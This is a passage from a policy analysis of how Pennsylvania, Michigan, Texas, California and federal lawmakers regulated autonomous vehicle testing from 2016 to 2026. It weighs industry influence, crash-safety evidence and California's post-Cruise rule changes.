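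Carmakers criticized the document within days. Damon Porter of Global Automakers, a lobbying group, said that Pennsylvania could set a precedent for "a patchwork of different state-by-state requirements," according to Automotive Fleet's *Pa. Formulating Self-Driving Vehicle Policy* (2016). In that statement, Porter opposed the state having its own policy but did not object to any particular requirement. Uber declined to comment. PennDOT took public comments until January 12, 2017, emailed a reply to everyone who wrote, and posted the questions and answers on its website.

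Global Automakers' rebuke is evidence against the simple view that companies on a committee write the rules to suit themselves. The evidence is limited because Global Automakers had no seat on the task force and may have been objecting to what competitors of its member companies had agreed to. Uber's and General Motors' own testimony three months later is better evidence.

### The hearing of March 2017

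PennDOT needed a statute to make the policy binding, and it asked for an unusual one that would let it issue policies and standards without going through the state's normal rulemaking procedure. Cohen had told WHYY that the procedure was "slow, cumbersome and rigid." At the hearing, Myers asked legislators to exempt the policies from the two state laws that govern how agencies adopt regulations.

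California's experience supports Cohen, since its DMV missed its statutory deadline for deployment rules by three years. But the normal procedure forces an agency to publish a draft and hear from people it would not otherwise meet. When the state skips that step, a union or cyclists' group without a seat on the task force may lose its only chance to be heard, while a company with a seat loses little.

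Senate Bill 427 was a compromise under which PennDOT would issue a statement of policy but take public comments and submit it to legislative review. Myers thought a court challenge was likely because the result would be neither a regulation nor a plain policy. One clause required PennDOT to reply in writing to every company that was testing or might test in the state, but made replies to everyone else optional. Myers asked legislators to delete the clause because PennDOT could not tell a potential tester from any other commenter.

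Companies might have liked much of the bill. According to a summary prepared for legislators and filed with the *Joint Statement of Ford Motor Company and ARGO AI* (2017), testers would report to the state only crashes serious enough for police to record, and nobody outside PennDOT could see what they submitted. Cities could not regulate the tests.

The industry's witnesses nevertheless criticized it:

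- Lieu (2017), in *Testimony of Chan Lieu*, spoke for a coalition that Ford, Waymo, Lyft, Uber and Volvo had founded. Lieu opposed approval in advance, preferred the federal system of self-certification, and wanted the bill to cover public use as well as testing.
- Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers' *Testimony in Opposition to Senate Bill 427* (2017) asked for operation without a human driver, a single lead agency and a ban on local rules. It also sought immunity when somebody else modified a manufacturer's car, a protection close to the one carmakers had failed to get in California in 2012.
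- Shapiro (2017), in *Testimony of Shari Shapiro*, described Uber's 500 jobs in Pittsburgh and the growth of a local caterer that fed its staff.

General Motors joined the drafting committee but fought the resulting bill through its trade association, the Alliance. In *Senate Bill 427 Testimony*, Perry (2017) thanked the sponsor and the task force on the company's behalf and asked for an end to the requirement of a human driver. At the same hearing, the Alliance said the bill would obstruct the industry with no clear benefit to safety.

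Companies knew their cars but sometimes misread the bill. Ford and Argo complained that it required a human in the driver's seat of a Level 4 car. According to the summary for legislators, however, companies could test at Levels 3, 4 and 5 without anyone in that seat, and Myers also understood the bill to allow remote control at Levels 4 and 5.

The industry's most thorough opponent was Marshall, the head of the state's insurance federation, who joked in *Senate Bill 427* (Marshall, 2017) that people saw insurers in this debate as "the Flintstones opining on the Jetsons." Marshall wanted a separate application for each level of automation, and immediate reports of computer malfunctions, security breaches and human interventions. Marshall and Myers also found flaws in the bill that took no knowledge of robotics to see. Marshall called the $200 application fee "ludicrously low" and could not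 tell what the bill meant by requiring a tester to "possess" PennDOT's statement of policy. Myers pointed out that the bill did not require the tester to comply with it.

PennDOT took the stricter side on several points. It wanted to bind testers to its policies, give companies already testing a grace period of three months instead of a year, and keep only trade secrets and personal information confidential. It also asked legislators to drop a clause that let it cap the number of approvals, and questioned a maximum fine of $1 million.

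The file also contains questions drafted for legislators to put to the witnesses. One asked companies how often their operators had to take over and what they would consider a good or bad figure, which would have left the companies to suggest the standard for judging their own cars. Another asked whether they would "invest or divest in Pennsylvania" if the bill passed, which invited a threat that legislators could not check.

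### PennDOT's guidance after the Tempe crash

The legislature had still not acted when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. Cohen said in Government Technology's *Pennsylvania Sets Stage for Increased AV Oversight* that Pennsylvania law did not mention automation and therefore allowed it, as long as a licensed driver sat at the wheel. PennDOT could only ask companies to cooperate. In April, Richards announced a voluntary policy under which they would file a "Notice of Testing," and PennDOT published fuller guidance in July.

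Informed Infrastructure's *PennDOT Outlines Policy Action Plan for Increased Safety Oversight* describes the April version, and its *PennDOT Issues Guidance for Increased Safety Oversight of Highly Automated Vehicles* describes the July version.

| Subject | April 2018 | July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that share technology with one under NTSB investigation | Company halts testing at once if the cars share hardware or software | PennDOT may suspend the company if the cars share proprietary driving software |
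| Where tests take place | Routes or geographic location | Counties, plus the roads if all tests are on limited-access highways |
| Driver training and insurance | Proof of both | Acknowledgment of both |
| Second person in the car | Not mentioned | Required on roads posted above 25 mph, unless PennDOT accepts a plan for enhanced driver training |
| Safety plan | Not mentioned | A risk mitigation plan or the federal self-assessment |
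| Later changes to the program | Not mentioned | Company must report material changes |

Between the two versions, PennDOT consulted the task force and more than a dozen AV companies. PennDOT did not attribute any change to anyone in either announcement, but the changes in the first three rows are ones a company would want. At least one of them had a good technical reason. Developers may buy the same sensors from the same suppliers, so the April wording could have stopped companies whose cars did not use Uber's software, a problem that a developer was well placed to point out.

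The changes in the last three rows added burdens that match what had gone wrong in Tempe. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one and had no formal safety plan. PennDOT could require a second person without understanding how a car classifies pedestrians.

PennDOT also asked for six items of data twice a year. Three covered miles, counties and types of road, and the other three covered employees, new jobs and new facilities. PennDOT did not ask for disengagements. Axios' *Amid AV safety concerns, regulators focus on humans behind the wheel* (2018) contrasted Pennsylvania's emphasis on drivers with California's emphasis on disengagement reports. Pennsylvania avoided a figure that companies could calculate in different ways, but it had no regular measure of how well the software drove.

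A company that met the conditions received an authorization letter, valid for a year. PennDOT could revoke the letter, but no law required a company to have one. Such guidance is often called soft law. The Mercatus Center, a research center that writes on technology policy, noted that critics usually say soft law lacks enforcement and legitimacy, while defenders usually say it can keep up with new technology. PennDOT's guidance took effect less than four months after it was announced.

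PennDOT also pressed for changes it could not make itself. It wanted the federal safety checklist to become mandatory, and it called for independent certification modeled on Underwriters Laboratories, a company that tests the safety of electrical products. It also urged the industry to pay for an independent technical review body and follow its recommendations. PennDOT probably would not have asked for these changes if it had simply adopted the companies' outlook.

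### From the 2016 text to Act 130

In 2018 the state also legalized some platoons and created a Highly Automated Vehicle Advisory Committee. The committee later drew up principles for a broader law because, according to PennDOT, it knew how hard it was to get every stakeholder to agree. The committee recommended that companies certify their own compliance, as Lieu had urged in 2017. It also wanted them to test in Pennsylvania before operating commercially and to send PennDOT regular performance figures.

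Two bills followed in 2022. *Comments on PA SB-965 Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) objected that the Senate bill created a permitting process only for truck platoons, and that any other company seemed to need only the right note on a car's title to begin testing. The comments proposed permits and a recognized training standard for test drivers. Donna Oberlander, who sponsored the House bill, was more worried about competition. The Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Oberlander’s HAV Testing Bill Headed to Governor* argued that 23 states had passed their own laws and that Pennsylvania could now "lose out to other states." The state's chamber of commerce, PA Chamber, said it had worked on the bill with the AV and insurance industries.

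Governor Tom Wolf signed Oberlander's bill as Act 130 on November 3, 2022, and most of it took effect the following July. According to *PA Governor Signs Autonomous Vehicle Bill* (Walters and Watkins, 2022), a company obtains a certificate of compliance by certifying itself and may then operate without a safety driver.

The table compares the act, as PennDOT (2024) describes it, with the recommendations of 2016.

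| Provision | Recommendation, 2016 | Act 130 | Who had asked for the change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Testing proposal and contract with PennDOT | Certificate by self-certification | The coalition founded by Ford, Waymo, Lyft, Uber and Volvo |
| Cars with no driver | Notice to PennDOT, which could demand a demonstration | Allowed for certificate holders | General Motors and other carmakers |
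| City roads | Cities could ask PennDOT for temporary limits | Cities get ten days' written notice and may not single out AVs in their traffic rules | Carmakers, with support from Ford and Argo |
| Platoons | Two commercial vehicles, more on request | Three trucks, buses or military vehicles, one of which may follow without a driver | PennDOT, for some unmanned vehicles |

The insurance requirement also fell. The first bill of 2016 and the proposed testing contract specified $5 million in coverage. The advisory committee asked for coverage that was sufficient but also "reasonably priced" and "reasonably available," and the bill that the House passed in 2022 required at least $1 million, according to Land Line's *Pennsylvania House advances autonomous vehicle bill*. California still required $5 million for testing. No published document shows who proposed the lower figure.

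Compared with the 2016 recommendations, policy moved toward the industry, and the companies had requested most of the changes in writing. That meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But the 2016 recommendations are a problematic baseline because they never became law, and under the law in force a company needed only a licensed driver. Act 130 dropped the driver requirement but added a binding certificate, notice to cities, and a deadline for telling PennDOT about serious crashes. PennDOT sets that deadline, which cannot be shorter than six hours. The secretary can also ban a vehicle from the highways as a hazard.

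Technical expertise explains little of the shift. Companies did not need to prove anything about their software to win self-certification or a ban on local rules. They asked for both in 2017, when the existing law already let them test, and failed. By 2022 that law was holding them back because it required a driver and other states did not. Oberlander's argument about rivals was also easier to understand than any argument about sensors.

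Cities lost the most. Pittsburgh had a council member on the original task force, and the 2016 recommendations gave cities a way to ask for restrictions. Under Act 130, a city can regulate traffic on its streets, but only with rules that treat AVs like other vehicles. PennDOT is the sole regulator, with an exception for commercial operations. Its guidebook for municipalities covers how to prepare for AVs.

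Unions and disability groups gained places on committees. PennDOT's later list of task force members includes the union federation AFL-CIO, AARP, the Insurance Federation and more developers, such as Argo, Aurora and Cruise. Act 130 gives the advisory committee 24 members. Two represent labor organizations, one people with disabilities, one cyclists, pedestrians or motorcyclists, and one a municipality. The labor secretary, whose department was absent in 2016, also has a seat. Three seats go to companies developing AVs. The academic seat goes to an institution "engaged in developing highly automated vehicles," so a university such as Carnegie Mellon qualifies because it also builds the cars.

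The committee must report each year on jobs, the economy, mobility, access for people with disabilities, and possible changes to the law. This gives labor and disability groups a formal place to raise their concerns. The committee can evaluate crashes but cannot penalize anyone, and the companies still certify their own cars.

PennDOT says it adopted its first guidelines for driverless operation in October 2024, after consulting the industry and the committee and taking public comments. The guidelines also set conditions for operating a car remotely. *Automated Vehicles*, PennDOT's current guide, also describes the department as writing the rules in collaboration with the committee. A company with a California permit still needs a Pennsylvania certificate, unless the two states agree otherwise. Private individuals cannot hold a certificate, and PennDOT says the legislature would have to pass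 a new law before they could own such a car.

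## Other states and the missing federal rules, 2013 to 2026

In the summer of 2016, General Motors and Uber sat on the same task force in Pennsylvania, while in Michigan General Motors was supporting bills that would have stopped Uber from running an automated ride service on its own. The companies had the same expertise in every state, so expertise alone cannot explain why the states' rules differed so much.

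### Michigan's definition of a manufacturer

Michigan had allowed companies to test self-driving cars since 2013. Four Senate bills in 2016, known together as the SAVE Act, also let companies offer rides to the public. Detroit Regional Chamber's *SAVE Act Paves Way for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Michigan* (2016) describes the August 31 committee hearing at Nexteer Automotive, a car parts maker in Saginaw. Nexteer, General Motors and Ford testified in favor. The committee approved the bills without opposition, and the Senate passed them a week later.

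The bills reserved the new ride services for a "motor vehicle manufacturer." The Senate-passed version of Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 995* (2016) defined this as a company that had "manufactured and distributed" motor vehicles in the United States that met federal safety standards. An established carmaker qualified even if it had never tested a self-driving car. Google did not qualify because it had never sold a car, although its cars had driven themselves for more than a million miles.

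The final act, Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 995* (2016), kept this definition but also let a company qualify if it had built automated vehicles that met federal standards, had driven them a million miles on public roads with a test driver and the system engaged, and had $10 million in insurance. The law firm Dykema, in *Michigan's Governor Signs Historic Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2016), called this the one important difference from the Senate's text and named Lyft, Uber and Google as examples of companies that could qualify. Those companies had the clearest reason to ask for the change, but neither version of the bill records who asked for it.

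The second route was hard to qualify for, because it required a hundred times the mileage Nevada had asked for in 2012. Carmakers did not have to meet this requirement. *Michigan's New Automated Vehicle Legislation*, a commentary by the law firm Miller Canfield, found the definition of a manufacturer unclear. A company that bought ordinary cars and fitted its own system to them might count as a manufacturer, or it might need a joint venture with one.

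Michigan's definition favored companies that knew how to build cars over those that knew how to automate them. The following spring, four antitrust lawyers argued in *The SAVe Act* (Lange, Licht and colleagues, 2017) that it would shut out companies such as Uber, Nvidia, Microsoft and the parts supplier Bosch, at least on their own. They cited California's reports for 2016, in which technology companies had driven hundreds of thousands more autonomous miles than carmakers and had needed their drivers to take over less often. The takeover rates are weak evidence because companies counted takeovers differently, but the mileage is harder to dispute.

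Lange and colleagues argued less convincingly that states needed no new law because they could already take unsafe cars off the road. They cited California's revocation of Uber's registrations in December 2016, but California revoked them because Uber had no testing permit, and it could require a permit only because it had passed a law on self-driving cars.

A definition like Michigan's could have a public purpose, because a manufacturer certifies the whole vehicle, can recall it, and usually has enough money to pay for a crash. But a company can do all of this without having sold cars, and the act's insurance requirement could have ensured that every company could cover crash costs. The act did not require carmakers to show anything about their software. Under the Michigan Legislature's *2016 PA 0333* (2016), a company could take part in a "SAVE project," a ride service within a set area,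 by certifying that it was a manufacturer and that its cars had an automated driving system, a data recorder and automatic crash notification. Lange and colleagues thought the last item seemed tailored to products like General Motors' OnStar, although the act's definition is general and names no product.

Michigan law also shields carmakers from liability for damage caused by modifications that others made without their consent, a protection California had refused them in 2012. But according to a Michigan Legislature analysis, a manufacturer had to insure every car in a SAVE project and assume liability whenever the automated system was at fault. General Motors supported these bills in 2016, then asked California in 2017 to narrow a similar responsibility. It may have thought the burden worth accepting in a state whose law also kept competitors out.

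Michigan fits Stigler's theory better than Nevada or California does, because its draft bill gave established firms control over who could enter the business. But the legislature loosened that control before the bill became law, and Carpenter and Moss's standards would still require evidence that the carmakers had obtained the original wording. Lange and colleagues, citing an Associated Press investigation, described the SAVE Act as model legislation "reportedly promoted by General Motors." They found similar bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Oregon and Tennessee. The Massachusetts and Tennessee versions also required a company to have distributed vehicles, while Oregon's definition was somewhat broader. As of April 2017, only Michigan had enacted such a bill.

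### States that opened the field and closed it to cities

Texas, which had no car company on the scale of General Motors or Ford to protect, passed Senate Bill 2205 in 2017. The law allowed a car to drive itself with nobody aboard if it was registered, insured, equipped with a recording device and able to obey traffic law. Companies needed no permit. The law also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own automated driving rules, so the Texas motor vehicle department could not have written rules like California's even if it had hired experts.

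Florida passed a similar law in 2019 that prohibits local governments from imposing taxes, fees or other requirements on self-driving cars. In 2015, Tennessee stopped cities from banning cars merely because they had autonomous technology. Michigan barred local fees and rules for automated ride networks until the end of 2022.

| Law | Who may operate with no driver | State approval | City rules |
|---|---|---|---|
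| Michigan, 2016 | For public rides, carmakers, or companies with a million test miles and $10 million in insurance | None | Barred for ride networks until the end of 2022 |
| Texas, 2017 | Any company whose cars meet the conditions in the law | None | Barred |
| California, 2018 | Holders of a driverless testing or deployment permit | DMV reviews an application | Cities receive notice of driverless tests |
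| Florida, 2019 | Any company whose cars meet the conditions in the law | None | Barred |
| Texas, 2025 | For commercial service, companies with state authorization | Company files statements about its cars; the state can suspend it | Barred |

Companies wanted every state to bar cities from making their own rules, and they did not need technical knowledge to argue for this. A company that serves twenty cities would rather deal with one government than with twenty. But these bars take decisions away from cities, which know where their school crossings and fire stations are. When a city has the power to act, its officials can disagree. In October 2026, the Minneapolis city council failed to override the mayor's veto of a requirement for human safety monitors in self-driving cabs (Aued, 2026, *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*).

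The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, also promoted Arizona's light rules to other states as the "Arizona model." Companies and advocacy groups can influence laws less visibly through model bills than through testimony. A legislature with no experts can adopt a finished bill with little work, and its members may not notice what a definition excludes. Still, a copied bill does not prove that lawmakers were uninformed, since they might have wanted exactly what it contained.

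Texas tightened its law in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, which requires a company to get authorization from the Department of Motor Vehicles before it runs driverless vehicles commercially. The company has to state that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. This is mostly self-certification, as in Arizona's 2018 order, but the department can suspend or restrict an operator it considers a danger to the public, a power Texas had lacked for eight years.

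### The leverage of a company that can leave

A company that can move its test program has influence even over a regulator who knows the right rule. An extension of the earlier model, in which rules run from 0 (very lax) to 1 (very strict), shows this. Suppose two identical states both know that the right rule is 0.6, and the developer again wants a rule 0.1 laxer, at 0.5. Suppose hosting the tests is worth 0.04 to a state, on the same scale as the loss from a bad rule, and a state without tests neither gains nor loses.

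If one state offers 0.6, the other can offer 0.55. It then loses 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, far less than the 0.04 it gains. The first state has the same reason to go lower, and the bidding stops at 0.5, which is what the developer wants. The host loses 0.01, the same as if it had let the developer decide, so the states' knowledge makes no difference.

If the developer wants a rule 0.4 laxer, the bidding stops short of that, at a rule of 0.4. There the loss from laxity is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, which cancels the whole value of the investment, so the winner is no better off than the loser. A national minimum of 0.6 would end the bidding in both cases, and the states would be better off because one of them would still get the investment.

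Real companies are less mobile than this. A robotaxi company, which sells rides in driverless cars, needs large cities with many customers, and the number of such cities is limited. California's permits did not keep Waymo away. Of the 271.3 million miles the company had driven without a human driver by June 2026, about 149.5 million, or 55 percent, were in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Michigan was not among the five areas where Waymo reported mileage, but its snow may explain that better than its law.

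A company probably has the most leverage over a state before it has chosen a site, because many states can offer the depot, engineers and few good roads that a test program needs. Once it has customers in Austin, it has much more to lose by leaving. That might help explain why Texas could add an authorization requirement in 2025, though by then the state also had more driverless cars on its roads and more reason to want control over them.

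### Comparing all the states at once

Comparing many states might show whether competition or expertise drove the rules. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) uses the National Conference of State Legislatures' database of state AV laws from 2010 to 2023 to record which states had laws on six subjects: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data. The analysis counts and compares laws but does not test what caused them.

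It found that state rules varied widely. Eighteen states had authorized testing on public roads, but only five had addressed the privacy of vehicle data. Northeastern states tended to be cautious, while Southern states such as Texas and Florida tended to be permissive. Florida let the operator of a self-driving car use a phone, which other drivers may not do. Connecticut and New Hampshire set up groups to study AVs, and Kansas created an advisory committee. Mallinson and colleagues concluded that this fragmentation raises companies' costs, because they must learn and meet several sets of rules, but also gives them bargaining power over states competing for their business. A company can settle in a favorable state and then press other states to match its rules.

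However, the bargaining argument rests on earlier research, and the AV data do not test it. Competition for investment could explain why Southern states are permissive, but so could legislators' own dislike of regulation, without any company asking for looser rules. Separating the two explanations would require data on when companies approached each state, what they offered, and how the bill changed afterward. Testing the role of expertise would require some measure of what each state's officials knew.

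The categories are also rough. The examples of commercial AV policy include an Indiana change to fuel taxes and a Connecticut law that lets officials enter private property to restore railroad service, and neither has much to do with self-driving cars. A count of laws would miss much of what governed testing in practice. California's detailed requirements are in DMV regulations, Arizona used executive orders until 2021, and Pennsylvania relied on voluntary guidance for four years.

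### Why the states had to decide

The states had this freedom because the federal government set no standard for automated driving. The safety assessment NHTSA introduced in 2016 was voluntary, as the agency made explicit in 2017. Congress considered its own rules at the same time. Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* recounts how the Senate's AV START bill died at the end of 2018 and Representative Bob Latta of Ohio tried again in 2021 without success.

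In June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 replaced voluntary reporting with a requirement that companies report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order produced the first national data on such crashes, but it set no standard for how well a car must drive. It also did not collect mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in February. The bill would bar a company from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's own conclusion that the system does not present an unreasonable risk. It would describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the car can drive, the hazards the company analyzed, and the criteria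 it used to accept the results. The company would have to send the document to NHTSA only if the agency asked for it.

The lack of an agreed passing mark stopped California's DMV in 2017. The bill would address this by letting each company choose its own mark and explain it. That could work well if NHTSA read the safety cases and had the staff to challenge them. At a January House hearing on the draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

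In exchange, states would lose some of their powers:

- They could not prohibit the sale of a system or vehicle whose maker had developed a safety case.
- They could not require companies to report the crashes covered by a new national database, which would replace the 2021 order for self-driving cars.
- They would keep control of traffic law, registration, inspections, insurance and the management of congestion.

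The bill restricts bans on making and selling cars but does not mention permits to test or operate them. Whether California's permits would survive is therefore debatable, and companies would probably ask a court to decide. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about what the group called an unnecessary claim of federal authority.

Companies would have to report mileage to the database every quarter, which would fill the most important gap in the 2021 order, but this requirement would end after five years. They would have up to 30 days to report a crash. State agencies could see the reports but could not disclose confidential business information.

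An industry group representing Waymo and carmakers pushed for the bill while unions resisted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Companies that gain from competition between states may still want one national rule once they operate in many states. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. The objections concerned the limits on state law and how much data companies would report.

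Congress made more progress on self-driving trucks. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that included the first federal framework for them. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the bill's safety case would have to show that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. This is a stricter test than the absence of unreasonable risk, and the Department of Transportation would have two years to turn it into a standard. A committee including labor, police, insurers and safety advocates, as well as industry, would recommend further rules. By mid-June the House committee responsible for car safety still had no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, though its leaders hoped to add it to the highway bill.

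NHTSA's parent department has also been working on rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how AVs behave on the road. In October, though, Aued still described the federal government as reluctant to regulate robotaxis, with states and cities filling the gap. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that states were also writing rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits.

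### Did permissive rules harm the public?

The best evidence that companies can run driverless cars safely comes from Waymo. Its analysis covers the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets (about 183 instead of about 1,024), and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

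Waymo's staff designed the study and chose the comparison, and the company has much to gain from the result. But the crash counts come from reports that federal law requires, and Waymo publishes the list so that others can repeat the work. Waymo must report even minor contacts, while human drivers often do not call the police. The company therefore raised the injury crash figure for human drivers to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without this correction, the 82 percent would fall to roughly 74 percent, which is still a large difference. The comparison leaves out freeways and crashes to which a Waymo car contributed without touching anything.

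The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by auto insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Insurers pay for crashes, so they have a reason to want accurate figures. But IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's openness, under the heading of research partners.

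Both studies found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but they rank the cities differently. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives IIHS's reductions as 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction of the three in San Francisco, at 90 percent. Waymo's own injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, partly because Waymo adjusts it for the streets its cars use most. IIHS probably also counted a wider range of crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presented the Austin result as an exception to the good news, while Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

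These differences matter when comparing states. Hughes (2026) objected in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that data on human crashes are easy to get but data on AV crashes are much harder to sort through. Because a city's ranking can depend on the benchmark, neither study can show whether a state's rules made its streets safer or more dangerous.

Supporters of light rules can fairly argue that delaying self-driving cars also leads to injuries. If Waymo's estimate is right, a rule keeping its cars off the road would have led to about 840 more injury crashes. But more than half of its miles were in California, which required permits, so the benefit did not depend on having no rules. Waymo's injury rates were lower in Phoenix and Austin than in its two California markets, but traffic differs between these cities and the same company ran the cars in all of them, so state rules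 may not explain the difference.

Permissive rules matter most for the least careful companies they admit. Arizona's rules allowed both Waymo and Uber to test, and California had also given both companies permits by the time of the Tempe crash. Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, and IIHS's research chief has said he hopes other companies will do the same. A state cannot calculate how often those companies' cars crash per mile unless they publish their mileage or the state requires them to report it.

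## California rewrites its rules after the Cruise suspension, 2023 to 2026

A state that requires companies to hand over data must also decide who may see it and find out whether anything is missing. California's DMV had a dispute over each issue before it rewrote its rules in 2025 and 2026.

### A sealed application and an incomplete account

In January 2022 Waymo sued the DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret. Someone had requested the application under the state's public records law, and the DMV had told Waymo it would release the full text unless a court stopped it. The disputed passages covered how Waymo would handle emergencies, what it would do if a car went somewhere it should not, and how its cars coped with San Francisco's tunnels and steep hills. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo the next month.

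Waymo could fairly argue that its rivals would profit from answers it had found through years of testing. But a fire department or a university engineer would also have had good reasons to read about the tunnels. The DMV kept a complete copy, so the department knew no less after the ruling, but its small staff were now almost the only people outside the company who could spot a mistake. Wagner described outsiders who lacked the resources to keep up with a company's documents, whereas in this case outsiders could not get the documents.

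The dispute with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was over what the DMV itself had learned about a crash in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman near Market Street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet.

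Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day and showed them video. According to the DMV, the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown everything. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

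Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024, the firm reported that it had not found a plan by Cruise's leaders to deceive regulators. It concluded that staff had intended the video to show officials what happened, but that poor internet connections had probably interrupted it in some meetings. It also found that nobody had told the officials about the dragging, although senior people already knew. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

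Cruise's fines were small, and losing its permits and the trust of the officials who issued them cost it far more. It paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

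A regulator can treat a company's silence as a bad sign only if it knows the company has something to disclose. The DMV did not know the car had moved a second time, so it had no reason to ask about that movement.

### From draft to final rules

The California DMV published a draft of its new rules on April 25, 2025, held a hearing in San Francisco on June 10, and revised the text in December 2025 and January 2026. The rules became final on April 28, 2026. The DMV's accompanying Final Statement of Reasons explains each change and answers commenters by name, which its 2018 statement had not done.

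Of the 30 people who spoke at the hearing, 23 represented developers or their trade association, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, and five represented chambers of commerce and other business groups. The other two came from a county transportation agency and a taxi workers' group. The 80 letters were more varied, and 27 came from private individuals. However, the DMV classed 22 members of the public as generally opposed and said that it did not respond to general comments. Consumer Watchdog and the Personal Insurance Federation did not send letters, though both had taken part in 2017. Their absence is consistent with information capture, but the 2025 draft also had no liability clause like the one that had prompted them to take part.

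| Provision | Draft, April 2025 | Requested change | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Expanded reports | Developers: drop them | Replaced by reports of system failures and of stuck driverless cars |
| Remote assistants | Each needs a DMV permit | Developers: assistants do not drive | No permit; company keeps license records |
| Truck routes | Company lists every route and local road | Developers: too burdensome | No list |
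| Trucks on local roads with limits of 25 mph or less | Mostly barred | Aurora, Daimler, Gatik, Kodiak, Stack: lift the bar | Kept, except on direct routes between freight sites |
| Hard braking | Written account of causes and remedies | Developers: too much manual work | Data only, and only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
| Safety case changes | Sent within ten business days if material | Developers: "material" is unclear | Sent with applications or on request |
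| Test miles in each phase | 50,000 for cars, 500,000 for trucks | Kodiak and Stack: arbitrary; Knight-Swift: too few for trucks | Kept |
| Outside experts | No explicit provision | DMV cites no request | DMV may have them review safety cases |
| Requests for information | Answer due in ten days by default | Developers: too short | Good-faith answer within a reasonable time |
| Targeted restrictions | DMV may limit a fleet's operations | Developers: show how a limit ends | Kept; DMV must lift a limit once the company has fixed the problem |

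The DMV mostly accepted developers' objections to paperwork but rejected most of their objections to limits on testing. It dropped several reports that companies would have had to send without being asked, often on the grounds that it could still request the information. It gave that reason for dropping reports on the causes of braking, the response times of crews who retrieve stuck vehicles, and updates to the safety case.

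The DMV therefore has less to read, which suits a small staff, but it has to know what to ask, and in the case of the Cruise crash it did not. The loss of the ten-day deadline and of a 72-hour deadline for preliminary answers after an incident matters for the same reason. Developers had argued that these periods were too short for a full investigation, which is a good reason to allow a partial answer first. The DMV says it can still set a shorter deadline when an incident is serious.

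Some changes should make it harder to repeat what Cruise did. The rules now list misleading information in any submission to the DMV, not only in the application, as grounds for suspending a deployment permit. For crashes, however, the DMV decided to collect the reports that companies already send to NHTSA, and it was one of these reports that led to Cruise's criminal fine. The DMV can ask for more detail about a crash, but anything a company leaves out of its federal report will now be missing from the state's copy too.

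The DMV did protect itself against a federal policy change like the one that undercut its safety assessment requirement in 2017. If NHTSA withdraws its crash reporting order, companies must keep reporting to California under the order's June 2025 terms, though the SELF DRIVE Act could still undo this requirement.

### The end of disengagement reports

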